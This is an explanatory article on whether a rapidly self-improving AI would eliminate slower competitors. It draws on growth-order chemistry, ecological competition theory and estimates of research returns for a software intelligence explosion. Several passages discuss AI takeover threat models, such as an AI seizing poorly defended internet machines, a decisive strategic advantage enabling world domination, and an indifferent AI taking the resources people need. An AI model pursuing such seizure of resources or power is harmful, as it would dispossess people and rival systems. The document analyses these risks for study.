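# Would a fast-growing AI drive out slower ones? Competition for resources and the survival of slow-growing systems

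## What would it mean for a fast AI to outcompete a slow one?

Researchers who study the future of AI have long asked whether a system that improves much faster than its rivals would displace them. The rivals could be other AIs, the companies and governments that direct those AIs, or people with no AI of their own. The question bears on how many powerful systems the world will end up with, and on whether a developer can go slowly for the sake of safety without losing out to faster rivals.

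Suppose two AI systems, A and B, draw on the same supply of chips and electric power. A "system" here means an AI together with the hardware it runs on and whoever directs it. The two start with equal ability, measured by the useful intellectual work each can do in a day. A doubles its ability every month, and B doubles its ability every year. After twelve months, A can do 4,096 times as much as at the start and B can do twice as much, so A can do about 2,000 times as much as B. Even if B had started with a thousand times A's ability, A would catch up in about eleven months.

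Whether B has lost depends on what losing means. B's share of the two systems' combined ability has fallen from half to about 0.05%. But B is twice as able as it was, and a smaller share doesn't by itself mean that B has lost any chips. A's growth harms B only if A needs the chips and power that B runs on, and can get them.

### Takeoff and self-improvement

Self-improvement is the usual reason for taking a doubling time as short as one month seriously. AI research is intellectual work, so an AI that is good at it can help design a better AI, which then gives more help with the next one. *When AI builds itself*, by the AI developer Anthropic, reserves the term "recursive self-improvement" for the complete loop, in which an AI system designs and develops its own successor with no human help. Anthropic says it has not reached that point. Partial versions, in which people set the direction and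 AI does much of the work, already exist.

In 2023 Tom Davidson, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, made a rough calculation of how monthly doubling might happen. The blog Astral Codex Ten walks through it. Suppose that 20,000 good researchers need two years, or 40,000 researcher-years, to double the efficiency of AI software. Suppose also that the easy discoveries run out, so that by the time an AI can match those researchers, the next doubling takes 100 times as much work, or 4 million researcher-years. Training such an AI takes so many chips that a tenth of them could afterwards run about 100 million copies of it. Together the copies would do 4 million researcher-years of work within weeks. Skeptics reply that most of the copies would soon sit idle, waiting for long training runs to finish and for factories to make new chips.

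All this would happen during takeoff, which Cotton-Barratt and Ord define as the time between the first AI of roughly human level and one that far exceeds people in almost every area. A fast takeoff lasts days, weeks or months, and a slow one lasts years or decades. Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, has proposed a test based on economic statistics instead. According to AI Impacts, his test counts a takeoff as slow if world output doubles over a complete four-year period before it first doubles within a single year.

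AI progress described as "slow" can still be very fast. Davidson, who expects gradual progress, forecast about three years between AI that could do a fifth of all jobs, weighted by economic value, and AI that could do all of them. He expected clearly superhuman AI within a year after that.

### What the systems compete for

An AI needs chips for training and for running afterwards, and with more chips it can run more copies or let each one think for longer. The chips need electricity, and data centers, power stations and chip factories need land. Money can buy all of these. Training also needs data, which differs from these resources in that copying it does not use it up, although its owner can refuse to share it.

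*The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (2013) collects blog posts from 2008 in which the economist Robin Hanson and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky argued about fast-growing AI. Yudkowsky observed there that many parties can use the same good design, unless patents stop them. Computing power is different, because an AI that took over poorly defended machines on the internet could then defend them against other AIs. Economists call such goods rival, because what one user takes is unavailable to others. A slow system can often copy a leader's idea, but it cannot run on a chip that the leader is already using.

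The leader doesn't need to be hostile, either. The Singularity Institute, the research group where Yudkowsky worked, attributed the danger to scarcity and dismissed the robot rebellion as science fiction. Humans need resources to survive, and an AI indifferent to people might use those resources for something else.

The supply of these things is growing, though, as factories add chips every year and utilities add power. As long as that continues, a leader can expand by taking most of the new supply while its rivals keep what they already have.

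### Three degrees of losing

Being outcompeted can mean holding a smaller fraction of total resources (loss of share), holding fewer resources in absolute terms (loss of resources), or ceasing to exist (elimination). Suppose A and B each start with 50 units of chips and the power to run them, and B needs at least 5 units to operate. The table shows three ways the contest could go.

| Total supply | Total at the end | B's units at the end | B's share | What has happened to B |
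|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grows a hundredfold | 10,000 | 100 | 1% | Loss of share only; B has twice what it started with |
| Grows tenfold | 1,000 | 10 | 1% | Loss of resources; B has a fifth of what it started with |
| Stays the same | 100 | 1 | 1% | Elimination; B has too little to run |

B ends with one percent in every case, so a forecast that the leader will hold 99 percent of the world's computing power is not enough to predict whether B survives. That also depends on how fast the total grows and how little B can live on. People, for example, need a minimum amount of food, water and space for housing.

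Still, losing share can be harmful. A system can grow richer for years while becoming steadily easier to dispossess, because the outcomes of auctions and wars depend on relative strength. A rival with a hundred times B's income can outbid B for the next power station, and perhaps for the one B is using now. If the rival has a hundred times B's forces, it may be able to seize them without paying.

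In the past, winners have displaced their rivals to very different degrees. Hanson pointed out that our form of life seems to have wiped out every trace of any other on Earth. Success was much less lopsided when farming and then industry arrived, which he attributed mainly to information leaking more easily between groups.

### Who the contenders are

The "AI" that wins or loses a competition may be a model, the company that owns it, or the country where the company is based, and the same event can be a defeat for one of these and a victory for another. When a developer replaces last year's model with a better one, the old model is gone and the company is stronger. If a company fails and a domestic competitor buys its data centers, the country may have lost nothing.

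Copies of one model can also work for different organizations. Katja Grace (2014), in *Superintelligence 7*, a set of notes for an online reading group, imagined an AI whose copies together outperform all of humanity. Its developer might have sold versions to half the economy, with thousands of separate organizations directing the copies for their own ends. The AI might then have no power over the world at all, because it would not be acting as one party. The model would in a sense have outcompeted every other, but its customers would still be competing with one another, much as before.

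### How the question developed

The statistician I. J. Good gave the classic statement of self-improvement in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965). He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. In a passage that Vernor Vinge quotes in the essay *Technological Singularity*, Good reasoned that designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design still better ones, and the resulting "intelligence explosion" would leave mankind behind. He did not discuss in that passage what would happen to a second machine finished a few months after the first.

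In 2008, Hanson summarized Yudkowsky's case as the claim that, whatever its initial handicap, "a system with a faster growth rate eventually wins." Yudkowsky did not fully accept this summary. He argued that an AI that feeds its output back into its own improvement will either make little progress or, above some threshold, improve very rapidly. Astral Codex Ten's *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* recounts that Hanson expected something more like the agricultural and industrial revolutions, with many inventors building on one another's work.

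Much of the vocabulary comes from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. *What is a Singleton?* (Bostrom, 2005) defines a singleton as a world order with a single decision-making agency at the top. The agency can fend off any threat to its supremacy, from inside or outside, and it controls major matters such as taxes and the division of territory. A world republic, a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine would qualify, and so could a moral code that enforces itself once enough people follow it. A singleton can contain a great variety of independent agents with their own goals, so slower AIs might survive inside one, provided they never grew strong enough to challenge it.

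The alternative is a multipolar outcome, in which several powerful AI systems or their owners coexist. Cotton-Barratt and Ord think a slow takeoff makes this more likely, because the first developer would probably license copies of its system and competitors would have time to catch up.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) connected the speed of takeoff with the number of survivors. Its key term is "decisive strategic advantage", a lead in technology and other assets large enough for complete world domination. In Grace's summary of the argument, leading projects in past technology races were a few months to a few years ahead of the next. The same delay produces a much larger gap in ability when growth is faster. If ability doubles every year, a project six months behind faces a leader about 1.4 times as able. If ability doubles every month, the leader is 64 times as able. If the whole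 takeoff lasts only a few weeks, the leader completes it before the follower begins its own.

A country can have such an advantage without using it. Grace's readers argued over whether the United States had one in 1945, when only it had atomic bombs. One thought it could have dominated the world if it had been willing to strike Soviet cities. Another doubted this because the Soviet Union had already survived losing much of its territory, army and industry to Germany. Grace added that even if the country could have dominated the world, no small group within the bomb project could easily have done so for itself.

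Christiano disagreed, writing for the same reading group. He wrote that new technologies normally spread, and that a small group with a clever invention still does research more slowly than everyone else combined. He thought a team with a billion-dollar budget would need roughly a 10,000-fold jump in productivity to outcompete the rest of the world, which he considered conceivable but unlikely. In *Takeoff speeds*, Christiano (2018) argued that we should not expect such a jump, because a slightly worse version of a powerful AI is easier to build, so somebody will build it first, and it will already have changed the world by the time the better one appears.

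### The main answers

Yudkowsky argued that one system can get so far ahead that it takes everything, and the others survive only if it lets them. Hanson and Christiano expect knowledge to spread quickly enough, through sale and imitation, for many systems to grow together and survive. A bleaker possibility is that no system wins, but competition removes the slow growers because those that use resources for anything other than growth keep falling behind those that don't. Bostrom had a version of this in mind when he listed arms races and undesirable evolution among the things a good singleton could prevent. He thought it more likely than not that a singleton would eventually form, but left open whether this would happen by conquest, agreement or gradual convergence.

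### The setting in 2026

Several laboratories, including Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, now build models of broadly similar strength. *Inside the Race to Make AI Build Itself* (Booth, 2026) describes companies including Anthropic and OpenAI as racing to automate AI research, and AI already does a growing share of that research. According to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?*, the evaluation group METR found Anthropic's models improving at nearly twice their earlier pace and credited most of the gain to AI, with human researchers still in control. The public cannot check much of the underlying evidence because, as METR notes in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of what the evaluators had found most informative, saying it "could accelerate other AI developers."

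## When does faster growth eliminate a competitor?

Hanson summarizes Yudkowsky's case as the claim that the faster grower eventually wins. Chemists and biologists have studied competition between fast- and slow-growing molecules and microbes for decades, and have found that this claim is true under some conditions and false under others. Much depends on whether the competitors share a limited supply of resources, and on how a competitor's growth changes as it gets bigger.

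One equation covers most of the cases:

dx/dt = k·x^n

Here x is the size of a competitor, such as a population of bacteria or a sum of money, and dx/dt is how fast it grows. The constant k measures efficiency. The exponent n, called the growth order, determines how much a competitor's size helps it grow. When n is 1, growth is exponential, and the percentage growth rate is the same at every size. When n is below 1, growth is sub-exponential, and the percentage rate falls as the competitor gets bigger. When n is above 1, growth is super-exponential, and the percentage rate rises with size, so each doubling takes less time than the one before.

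The equation comes mainly from research on the origin of life. Manfred Eigen and Peter Schuster used it in the 1970s to ask how the first genetic molecules could have competed and cooperated. *The monetary growth order* (von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry, 2012) recounts how chemists made the first artificial self-copying molecule in 1986. It was a piece of DNA six bases long that helped assemble copies of itself from two shorter pieces. Its growth order was about 1/2, because new copies tend to stick to old ones and a stuck molecule cannot be copied. Szathmáry then worked out what each growth order implies for survival.

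### Growth with nothing in short supply

Suppose two savings accounts start with the same balance and pay 10% and 5% a year, compounded continuously. After 100 years the first has grown about 22,000-fold and the second about 148-fold. The second now holds less than 1% of the combined money, even though none of its money went to the first.

Small departures from n = 1 make a large difference over a century. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry started with the 5% account and changed only the growth order. At n = 1, any balance grows 148-fold in 100 years. At n = 0.95, €1 grows 87-fold in that time, while €1 billion grows only 5.5-fold. At n = 1.01, the larger balance grows proportionally faster. The €1 account reaches 148-fold growth about two and a half years early, and the €1 billion account almost 15 years early.

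With n = 2 the effect is much stronger. Kamimura and Kaneko (2017), in *Exponential growth for self-reproduction in a catalytic reaction network*, give the solution as

x(t) = x(0) / (1 − x(0)·k·t)

Let A and B both have k = 0.1, and let A start at 1.0 and B at 0.9.

| Time | A | B | A divided by B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 0.9 | 1.1 |
| 5 | 2.0 | 1.6 | 1.2 |
| 9 | 10 | 4.7 | 2.1 |
| 9.9 | 100 | 8.3 | 12 |

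By time 9.9, A's head start of about 11% has become a twelvefold lead, and nearly all of the widening happens at the end. Halfway through, the two competitors are still similar in size, and an observer might reasonably expect them to stay that way. Under the formula, A reaches infinity at time 10 and B at about 11.1. Nothing real grows to infinity, so some resource must run short before then. Until it does, B grows too, reaching nine times its original size by time 9.9.

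### Competing for a fixed inflow

Chemists study competition for limited resources in a flow reactor, a stirred vessel into which food flows at a steady rate while the mixture flows out equally fast. The outflow removes the same fraction of every competitor, so each must keep growing to replace what it loses. Because the food supports only a limited total, eventually one competitor can increase only if another decreases.

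With n below 1, everyone survives. Take n = 1/2, so that growth depends on the square root of size, and consider a competitor that has shrunk to 0.01 of the total. The square root of 0.01 is 0.1. Its growth is proportional to 0.1 while its losses are proportional to 0.01, so it recovers. The same thing happens to any competitor that becomes rare enough. Two competitors with the same growth order settle at the ratio

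x₁/x₂ = (k₁/k₂)^(1/(1−n))

At n = 1/2 the exponent is 2, so an efficiency gap of 10 to 1 leads to a stable size ratio of 100 to 1, whatever the starting sizes.

Coexistence of this kind can leave the loser with very little. At n = 0.9 the exponent is 10, and the same efficiency gap produces a ratio of ten billion to one. The equation also includes no minimum size, although real competitors have one. If the slow AI needed at least 5 of the 100 available units of chips to operate, even the 100:1 outcome would eliminate it, because it would have only about one unit.

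With n equal to 1, the less efficient competitor disappears. Szilágyi, Zachar and colleagues (2017), in *Ecology and Evolution in the RNA World*, show why by following the ratio of two populations with growth rates r₁ and r₂:

x₁(t)/x₂(t) = [x₁(0)/x₂(0)]·e^((r₁−r₂)t)

Any difference in growth rates, however small, compounds until the slower population is a negligible share of the total. A head start only delays this. If two competitors start equal and grow at 10% and 5% a year, the slower one still holds 1% of the total after 92 years. If the rates differ by a tenth of a percentage point, its share takes about 4,600 years to fall that far. A forecast of exclusion without a timescale may therefore be of little practical use.

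When n is above 1, the outcome depends on starting size as well as efficiency. For n = 2, the competitor with the larger product of k and initial size wins. In the example above, B would need to be more than 11% more efficient than A to compensate for starting at 0.9. Kamimura and Kaneko call this "survival of the first", in contrast with survival of the fittest when n = 1 and survival of everyone when n is below 1. Once one competitor dominates, a small newcomer cannot displace it even with a better design.

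The further the growth order n exceeds 1, the better a newcomer's design has to be. A newcomer a hundredth of the leader's size needs 100 times the leader's efficiency at n = 2, but only about 1.6 times at n = 1.1. A growth order slightly above 1 therefore gives the leader some protection, but a good competitor can still overcome it.

Eigen and Schuster thought that the genetic code might have become universal through an early lead that later rivals could not overturn. Von Kiedrowski and Szathmáry see a parallel in the economist Brian Arthur's argument that knowledge-based firms enjoy increasing returns, which would favor an established firm over a better rival. The same rule would apply to a country whose economy grew super-exponentially.

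The evidence for lasting super-exponential growth in chemistry is weak. Eigen and Schuster's main candidate was the hypercycle, a ring of molecules in which each helps the next one to copy itself. In the models that Szilágyi and colleagues reviewed, an established hypercycle is hard for another hypercycle to replace, but mutant molecules that receive this help without helping the next molecule can destroy it from within. Szilágyi and colleagues judged the hypercycle evolutionarily unstable and recommended abandoning it as an explanation of early life.

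### Why the fastest grower can lose

Two populations that depend on the same single resource cannot both persist indefinitely at constant numbers. Ecologists call this n = 1 result competitive exclusion. In *The Struggle for Existence* (1934), the biologist Georgy Gause tested it on two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled organisms that eat bacteria. He kept them together in small tubes, and each day he renewed their food and removed a tenth of the population for counting.

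For about five days both species grew on unused food. By then they were eating everything Gause supplied, and *P. aurelia* had reached about 65 units of volume, against 25 for *P. caudatum*. After that, one species could grow only if the other shrank. Each daily removal made a little room, *P. aurelia* filled more than its share of it, and *P. caudatum* declined until none remained. In all Gause's experiments of this type, one species completely displaced the other.

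*P. aurelia* also grew faster in these tubes, with a growth coefficient of 1.12 against 0.79 for *P. caudatum*, but a follow-up shows that the faster grower does not always win. The bacteria that Gause had supplied as food produced waste that held *P. caudatum* back. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* grew faster without those bacteria, while *P. aurelia* tolerated waste better. Which species won depended on whether using food quickly or tolerating waste mattered more.

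The ecologist David Tilman later proposed a more exact rule. He defined R\* as the level of a resource at which a population's births balance its deaths. The population grows when the resource is above R\* and shrinks when it is below. When several species compete for one resource, the one with the lowest R\* eliminates the others, because it keeps growing until it has reduced the resource below the level they need.

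A common form of the growth equation shows how a slow grower can have the lower R\*. If S is the amount of unused resource, a population's growth rate per head is

μ·S/(S + K) − δ

where μ is its maximum growth rate, K is the amount of resource at which it reaches half that maximum, and δ is the rate at which it dies or washes away. Setting the expression to zero gives R\* = K·δ/(μ − δ). Suppose a fast species has μ = 2 and K = 10, and a thrifty one has μ = 1 and K = 2.

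| Loss rate δ | R\* of the fast species | R\* of the thrifty species | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 3.3 | 2.0 | Thrifty |
| 0.9 | 8.2 | 18 | Fast |

At a loss rate of 0.5, the fast species grows three times as quickly as the thrifty one when the resource is plentiful. As both species multiply, they deplete the resource. Once it falls to 2.5, the fast species is shrinking while the thrifty one is still growing, so the thrifty one takes over.

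Raising the loss rate to 0.9 reverses the result, because a population that loses members quickly has to replace them quickly. *Mortality causes universal changes in microbial community composition* describes a general pattern in which heavy dilution favors the species with the highest maximum growth rate, while light dilution can favor a slower one that grows well on scarce resources. This mechanism did not explain the shifts in that study's own experiments, so extra deaths can also change which species wins in other ways.

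The R\* rule has held up fairly well in tests. According to *Ecology and evolution of competitive trait variation in natural phytoplankton communities*, about three quarters of the tests in one meta-analysis supported Tilman's predictions, and 23 of 25 phytoplankton studies supported them strongly. Less is known about natural communities, where conditions keep changing.

A fluctuating supply can reverse the outcome. Burkart, Willeke and Frey (2022), in *Periodic temporal environmental variations induce coexistence in resource competition models*, modeled a fast-growing "opportunist" and a "gleaner" that can live on less food, with food arriving in bursts. When the gaps between bursts were short, the gleaner won as usual. Longer gaps shrank both populations so much that food was plentiful at the start of each burst. This favored the opportunist, and the gleaner died out. With intermediate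 gaps, the two advantages balanced and both species survived, but both died out if the gaps were too long.

A high growth rate matters most when resources are plentiful or when competitors keep losing what they have. In a steady, crowded environment, the ability to survive on few resources matters more.

### How slower growers survive

Competitive exclusion applies to a single shared resource, and most environments have several. *Mechanistic prediction of community composition across resource conditions and species richness* explains that, in Tilman's theory, two species can coexist if a different resource limits each one and each consumes more of the resource that most limits it. Each species then limits its own growth more than its rival's. According to *Ecology theory disentangles microbial dichotomies* (2023), the number of species that can coexist at equilibrium cannot exceed the number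 of limiting resources.

Competitors can coexist if they live in different places, just as they can if they use different resources. Gause gave the example of related tern species that live side by side in somewhat different niches. A species can persist indefinitely in one niche even if it loses everywhere else. Gause's tubes contained only one niche, so his results may not apply elsewhere.

Szilágyi and colleagues state the limit more generally. At equilibrium, there can be no more species than "regulating factors", which are factors that both affect a population's growth and change with the size of some population. Food is a regulating factor because eating reduces it. So is a predator that concentrates on whichever species is most common, because its attacks on a species increase as that species becomes more common. Temperature is not, because it can slow growth but doesn't change with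 population size.

Losses that rise with a species' own numbers therefore play an important part in protecting slower growers. Xu, Klausmeier and Zakem (2025), in *Density Dependence Promotes Species Coexistence and Provides a Unifying Explanation*, calculated how much such losses widen the range of conditions under which competitors can live together. An antitrust authority that acted only against the largest firm would work similarly, while a tax on every firm's electricity would be more like a change in temperature.

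Two species can even share a single resource if one gets to it first and the other can survive on less of it (has a lower R\*). The first takes what it can use, and the second lives on what remains. If the first species also had the lower R\*, it would leave too little for the other. *Coexistence under hierarchical resource exploitation* (2019) shows that, when species take turns in this way, the trade-off between early access and a low R\* is necessary and sufficient for coexistence.

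A more varied supply of resources does not always help the weaker competitor. *Increased nutrient diversity can induce loss of microbial diversity* reports an experiment that grew every possible pair of 14 microbial strains on 1, 8 or 16 nutrients. Greater nutrient variety increased competition and reduced coexistence. Extra resources protect a slow competitor only if it can use some of them better than its rivals, but a strong generalist may take the new ones too.

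### When the slower growth law wins

In each of the reactor results so far, the competitors shared a growth order and differed only in efficiency. It might seem obvious that an exponential competitor would displace a sub-exponential one, since it must eventually outgrow it. Sakref and Rivoire (2023), in *On the exclusion of exponential autocatalysts by sub-exponential autocatalysts*, found that the reverse can happen. ("Autocatalysts" are molecules that speed up their own production.)

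Their model is a flow reactor containing two kinds of molecule in amounts A₁ and A₂, and an amount R of the resource that both consume:

dA₁/dτ = κ₁·R·A₁^n₁ − A₁

dA₂/dτ = κ₂·R·A₂^n₂ − A₂

dR/dτ = R₀ − R − κ₁·R·A₁^n₁ − κ₂·R·A₂^n₂

In the first two equations, the first term is growth and the second is loss through the outflow. R₀ is the resource concentration in the inflow, τ is time relative to how quickly the reactor empties and refills, and κ is efficiency on the same scale.

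Let molecule 1 be exponential, with n₁ = 1 and κ₁ = 1, and let molecule 2 be sub-exponential, with n₂ = 1/2 and κ₂ = 2. Molecule 1 can grow only while R is above 1/κ₁ = 1, so on its own it survives whenever the supply R₀ exceeds 1. With a supply of 3, its amount would settle at 2, leaving 1 unit of resource unused.

If molecule 2 is in the reactor instead, it settles where A₂ = 4R². With the same supply of 3, that means 2.25 units of molecule 2 and only 0.75 of unused resource. A few copies of molecule 1 added at this point would need at least 1, so they die out. In general, the sub-exponential molecule excludes the exponential one when

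R₀ < 1/κ₁ + (κ₂/κ₁)^(1/(1−n₂))

which in this example is 1 + 4 = 5. Between 1 and 5, molecule 1 could live alone but cannot live alongside molecule 2.

This is because growth order describes how growth changes with size, not how fast a competitor grows at its current size. Molecule 2 grows faster than an equal amount of molecule 1 whenever that amount is below 4. If the supply is too small for the molecules to grow past that amount, molecule 1 never gains the long-run advantage of exponential growth.

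When the supply exceeds 5, both molecules survive, and all of the additional supply goes to molecule 1, the exponential one. Raising the supply from 10 to 100 increases molecule 1 from 5 units to 95, while molecule 2 stays at 4.

In these equations the exponential molecule can never eliminate the sub-exponential one, because the sub-exponential molecule's percentage growth rate rises without limit as it becomes rare. Sakref and Rivoire warn that this is unrealistic. The molecule's growth is sub-exponential because its copies stick together, but when there are few copies they seldom meet. At low numbers its growth therefore usually becomes exponential, with a finite rate, and it can die out.

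Kovács, Barabás and colleagues (2026), in *The ecology and evolution of sub-exponential replicators*, built that correction into a model that tracks single and paired molecules separately. They found that every species had survived only because the earlier equation was simplified. In their model, a species persists only if its growth rate when rare exceeds a threshold set by the rest of the community. When an exponential species is present, that threshold equals its growth rate. One simulated community had an exponential species with a rate of 2.0 and nine sub-exponential species. The five with higher rates could live beside it, but the four with lower rates could not enter however much the system's total capacity increased.

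The exponential species therefore has the lowest growth rate of all the survivors when each is rare, yet it absorbs every increase in total capacity, as in the worked example. The others do not shrink, but their share of the total keeps falling. Kovács and colleagues add that in a fluctuating environment such small populations can eventually die out by chance. So a species that loses share can be eliminated even when the average outcome is coexistence.

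Researchers disagree about how often living populations grow sub-exponentially. Many field studies have reported that growth per head drops steeply at first as a population expands, then more slowly, as a growth order below 1 implies. *Growth-density inversion in Escherichia coli reveals superlinear, not sublinear, density dependence* (Orr, Davis and colleagues, 2026) argues that statistical biases affect most such estimates. In its experiments with the bacterium *E. coli*, growth per head fell slowly at first and faster as the population became denser, as theories of resource competition predict. This counts against relying on sub-exponential growth to protect weaker competitors in general.

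### Which assumptions matter for AI

These models leave out much that would matter in a competition between AI systems. In them, competitors share one or a few resources that nobody owns and whose supply doesn't grow. The competitors don't trade, plan ahead or learn from one another, and their efficiency stays fixed.

The assumption of a fixed supply probably matters most, at least while the world is still building chip factories and power stations. If the exponential model is extended to a supply that grows at a rate g, a leader that already holds nearly everything grows at about g, and a slower rival grows at about g − (k₁ − k₂). Suppose the efficiency gap k₁ − k₂ is 20 percentage points a year. If the supply of chips grows by 30% a year, the rival's holdings still grow by about 10% a year, although its share keeps falling. If the supply stops growing, the rival's holdings shrink by about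 20% a year. A slow system could therefore grow for years, even though the same gap would eliminate it once the supply stopped growing.

Bacteria cannot reserve food, and the outflow removes the same fraction of every population each day. A company that owns its data centers, however, loses chips only when they wear out, become obsolete or change hands. Ownership therefore slows the competition but doesn't necessarily change who wins. The market counterpart to R\* may be the highest price for chips and power at which a system can still cover its costs. A slow AI that does useful work cheaply on old chips might be able to pay a higher price than a more capable one that needs much more computing for each task. But if the leader earns more from every chip, it can bid up the price until the slow system has to shut down. If chips become obsolete within a year or two, everyone must keep buying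 them, which favors fast growers much as heavy dilution does.

A slow system might survive by selling something to the leader or by joining with others against it. But a leader that can plan might act against rivals long before resources run short. Copying a better design would raise the slow system's efficiency, which is fixed in all of these models.

Even a good estimate of the growth order of AI research would not be enough to predict coexistence. Kovács and colleagues point out that sub-exponential growth protects weaker species only if each species limits its own growth more than it limits the growth of others. If an AI company's progress slows because its organization becomes unwieldy, its rivals have a chance to catch up. But if progress slows because the whole field has used up the easy discoveries, all the companies slow together, and the more efficient one can still drive out the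 rest.

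## Does AI self-improvement grow in a way that lets one system pull away?

AI developers already use their models to do AI research, and each better model can do more of it. This feedback loop speeds up if each improvement adds more than enough research capacity to produce the next, and fades if it doesn't. Economists measure this with the returns to research, r, which is the number of times the efficiency of AI software doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Software is twice as efficient if it does the same work with half the computing.

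Suppose researchers have put 1,000 years of work into a piece of software. If r = 1, another 1,000 years of work will double its efficiency. The next doubling will take 2,000 years of work, because the easy ideas are gone. But if AI does the research, the first doubling lets the same chips run twice as many AI researchers, so the 2,000 years of work take no longer than the 1,000 did. Each doubling takes longer than the last if r is below 1, and less time if r is above 1. The accelerating case, with the amount of hardware roughly fixed, is called a "software intelligence explosion".

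### From returns to growth order

Let S be the efficiency of the software and E the cumulative research effort. In suitable units, the definition of r gives

S = E^r

If AI does all the research on a fixed stock of chips, effort accumulates at a rate proportional to S:

dE/dt ∝ S

Differentiating the first equation gives dS/dt = r·E^(r−1)·dE/dt. Substituting E = S^(1/r) and the second equation then gives

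dS/dt ∝ S^(2 − 1/r)

This is the growth equation that chemists use for self-copying molecules, with growth order n = 2 − 1/r. An r of 1 gives exponential growth, an r of 1.2 gives an order of about 1.17, and any r below 1 gives sub-exponential growth. The table shows how long ten doublings, a roughly thousandfold improvement, would take if the first took one month.

| r | Growth order n | Time for the tenth doubling | Time for all ten |
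|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 0.75 | 4.8 months | 25 months |
| 1 | 1 | 1 month | 10 months |
| 1.2 | 1.17 | 11 days | 6.3 months |
| 2 | 1.5 | 1.3 days | 3.3 months |

An r slightly below 1 would still allow a thousandfold improvement, or about ten doublings, in about two years. Whether r is above or below 1 matters more after that. At r = 1.2, the formula predicts infinitely many further doublings in the three months after the tenth, so something outside the formula would have to stop them.

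The formula simplifies by assuming that r stays constant, that experiments never have to wait for chips, and that AI can do every part of the research. It also assumes that having more researchers can make up for having less capable ones. Tadepalli (2026) objects in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* that this would mean enough first-year computer science students could outdo Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

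### How returns became the central question

Good's argument for an intelligence explosion left open how much each machine would improve on the last. Yudkowsky (2013) made this the main question of *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*. He called it "returns on cognitive reinvestment", meaning how much more intelligence a system gains by using its intelligence to get better algorithms and computers. He noted that several people had written formulas for sharp speed-ups in economic growth, but that hardly anyone had treated Good's thesis formally.

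Yudkowsky proposed that each side draw its return-on-investment curve and state which past observations would prove it wrong. *“Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics” Released* (2013), MIRI's announcement that it had published his report, lists some candidates, including the evolution of human ancestors, the improvement of chess programs and Moore's Law, the long-running trend toward denser computer chips. People can read such records in more than one way. For example, the brains of the researchers behind Moore's Law stayed the same throughout, so the trend doesn't directly show what would happen if the researchers kept getting faster.

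### Estimates of r

Researchers usually estimate r by dividing the growth rate of software efficiency by the growth rate of research effort. Tadepalli, an economist at the research organization GovAI, estimates that efficiency grows 92% a year and effort 86%, both continuously compounded, which gives an r of 1.07. He bases the efficiency figure mainly on how quickly AI systems have come to need less computing to reach a fixed score on a test of graduate-level science. The effort figure is the growth in staff at leading AI companies.

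In *Will AI R&D Automation cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, written for the research group Forethought, Eth and Davidson (2025) made the best-known case that r could exceed 1. They compared how quickly software efficiency doubled in several fields with how quickly research inputs grew, and estimated that r was between 1 and 4. Later that year, Davidson and Thomas Houlden used data on computer vision (software that interprets images) and reached a central estimate of 1.2. Their range of 0.4 to 3.6, unlike the earlier one, included values below 1, at which the loop would fade.

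Tadepalli compared these estimates with several others. Erdil and colleagues (2024) studied chess programs. *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments* (Ho and Whitfill, 2025) covered language models and computer vision.

| Estimate | Software studied | Central value of r | Range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Eth and Davidson | Several fields | None given | 1 to 4 |
| Davidson and Houlden | Computer vision | 1.2 | 0.4 to 3.6 |
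| Erdil and colleagues | Chess | 0.83 | 0.53 to 1.12 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Language models | 1.89 | 1.07 to 3.21 |
| Ho and Whitfill | Computer vision | 1.26 | 0.73 to 2.09 |
| Tadepalli | Mainly language models | 1.07 | 0.45 to 2.52 |

Most of the central values are a little above 1, but only one of the ranges lies entirely above it. The estimates are weakest in the numerator, the rate of efficiency progress. Tadepalli notes that sources differ by a factor of ten on this rate, and calculates that knowing its true value would remove 45% of the uncertainty about whether an explosion occurs, compared with 24% for all his other inputs together.

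In Tadepalli's model, an explosion also requires AI to take over the remaining human research tasks fast enough, because those tasks hold back the rest of the work. To estimate that speed, he used METR's measurements of the longest software and research tasks that AI models complete half the time. That length has doubled about every 131 days since 2023, and he estimates that each doubling automates about 60% of the work that people still do.

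That gives returns of 3.45 on this second condition, well above the required 1, though the range is 0.60 to 8.22. When Tadepalli drew all his inputs at random from their plausible ranges, both conditions held in 49% of cases. He warns against reading this as the probability of an explosion, since the result depends on noisy data and on the ranges he chose. His model also leaves out the computing power used to run experiments.

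### The computing-power bottleneck

Some skeptics expect AI researchers to sit idle for lack of chips, because testing a new training method usually requires training a model with it, and better software can't create the hardware for that.

How serious this is depends on how easily research labor can replace computing power, which economists measure with the elasticity of substitution. If the elasticity is above 1, more researchers can make up for scarce chips, for example by choosing experiments more carefully or running smaller ones. If it is below 1, a fixed stock of chips caps research output, however many researchers there are.

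Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to infer the elasticity from spending by OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Over that period, computing became much cheaper relative to salaries. If the companies could easily replace one with the other, they should have responded by buying far more computing per employee. They did, and the estimated elasticity was 2.58, which would imply that limited computing would not prevent an intelligence explosion.

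But the number of experiments may be a better measure than the amount of computing, because a realistic test of an idea has to grow as the leading models do. Whitfill and Wu therefore ran a second version of their analysis, in which the input was the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models. Although computing had become cheaper, the price of one such experiment had risen faster than wages. The estimated elasticity in this version was −0.10, which is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that more researchers add nothing without more experiments.

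With an elasticity below 1, Whitfill and Wu's model produces an explosion only if ideas become easier to find as software improves. They consider this implausible because it would mean human researchers alone could set off an explosion.

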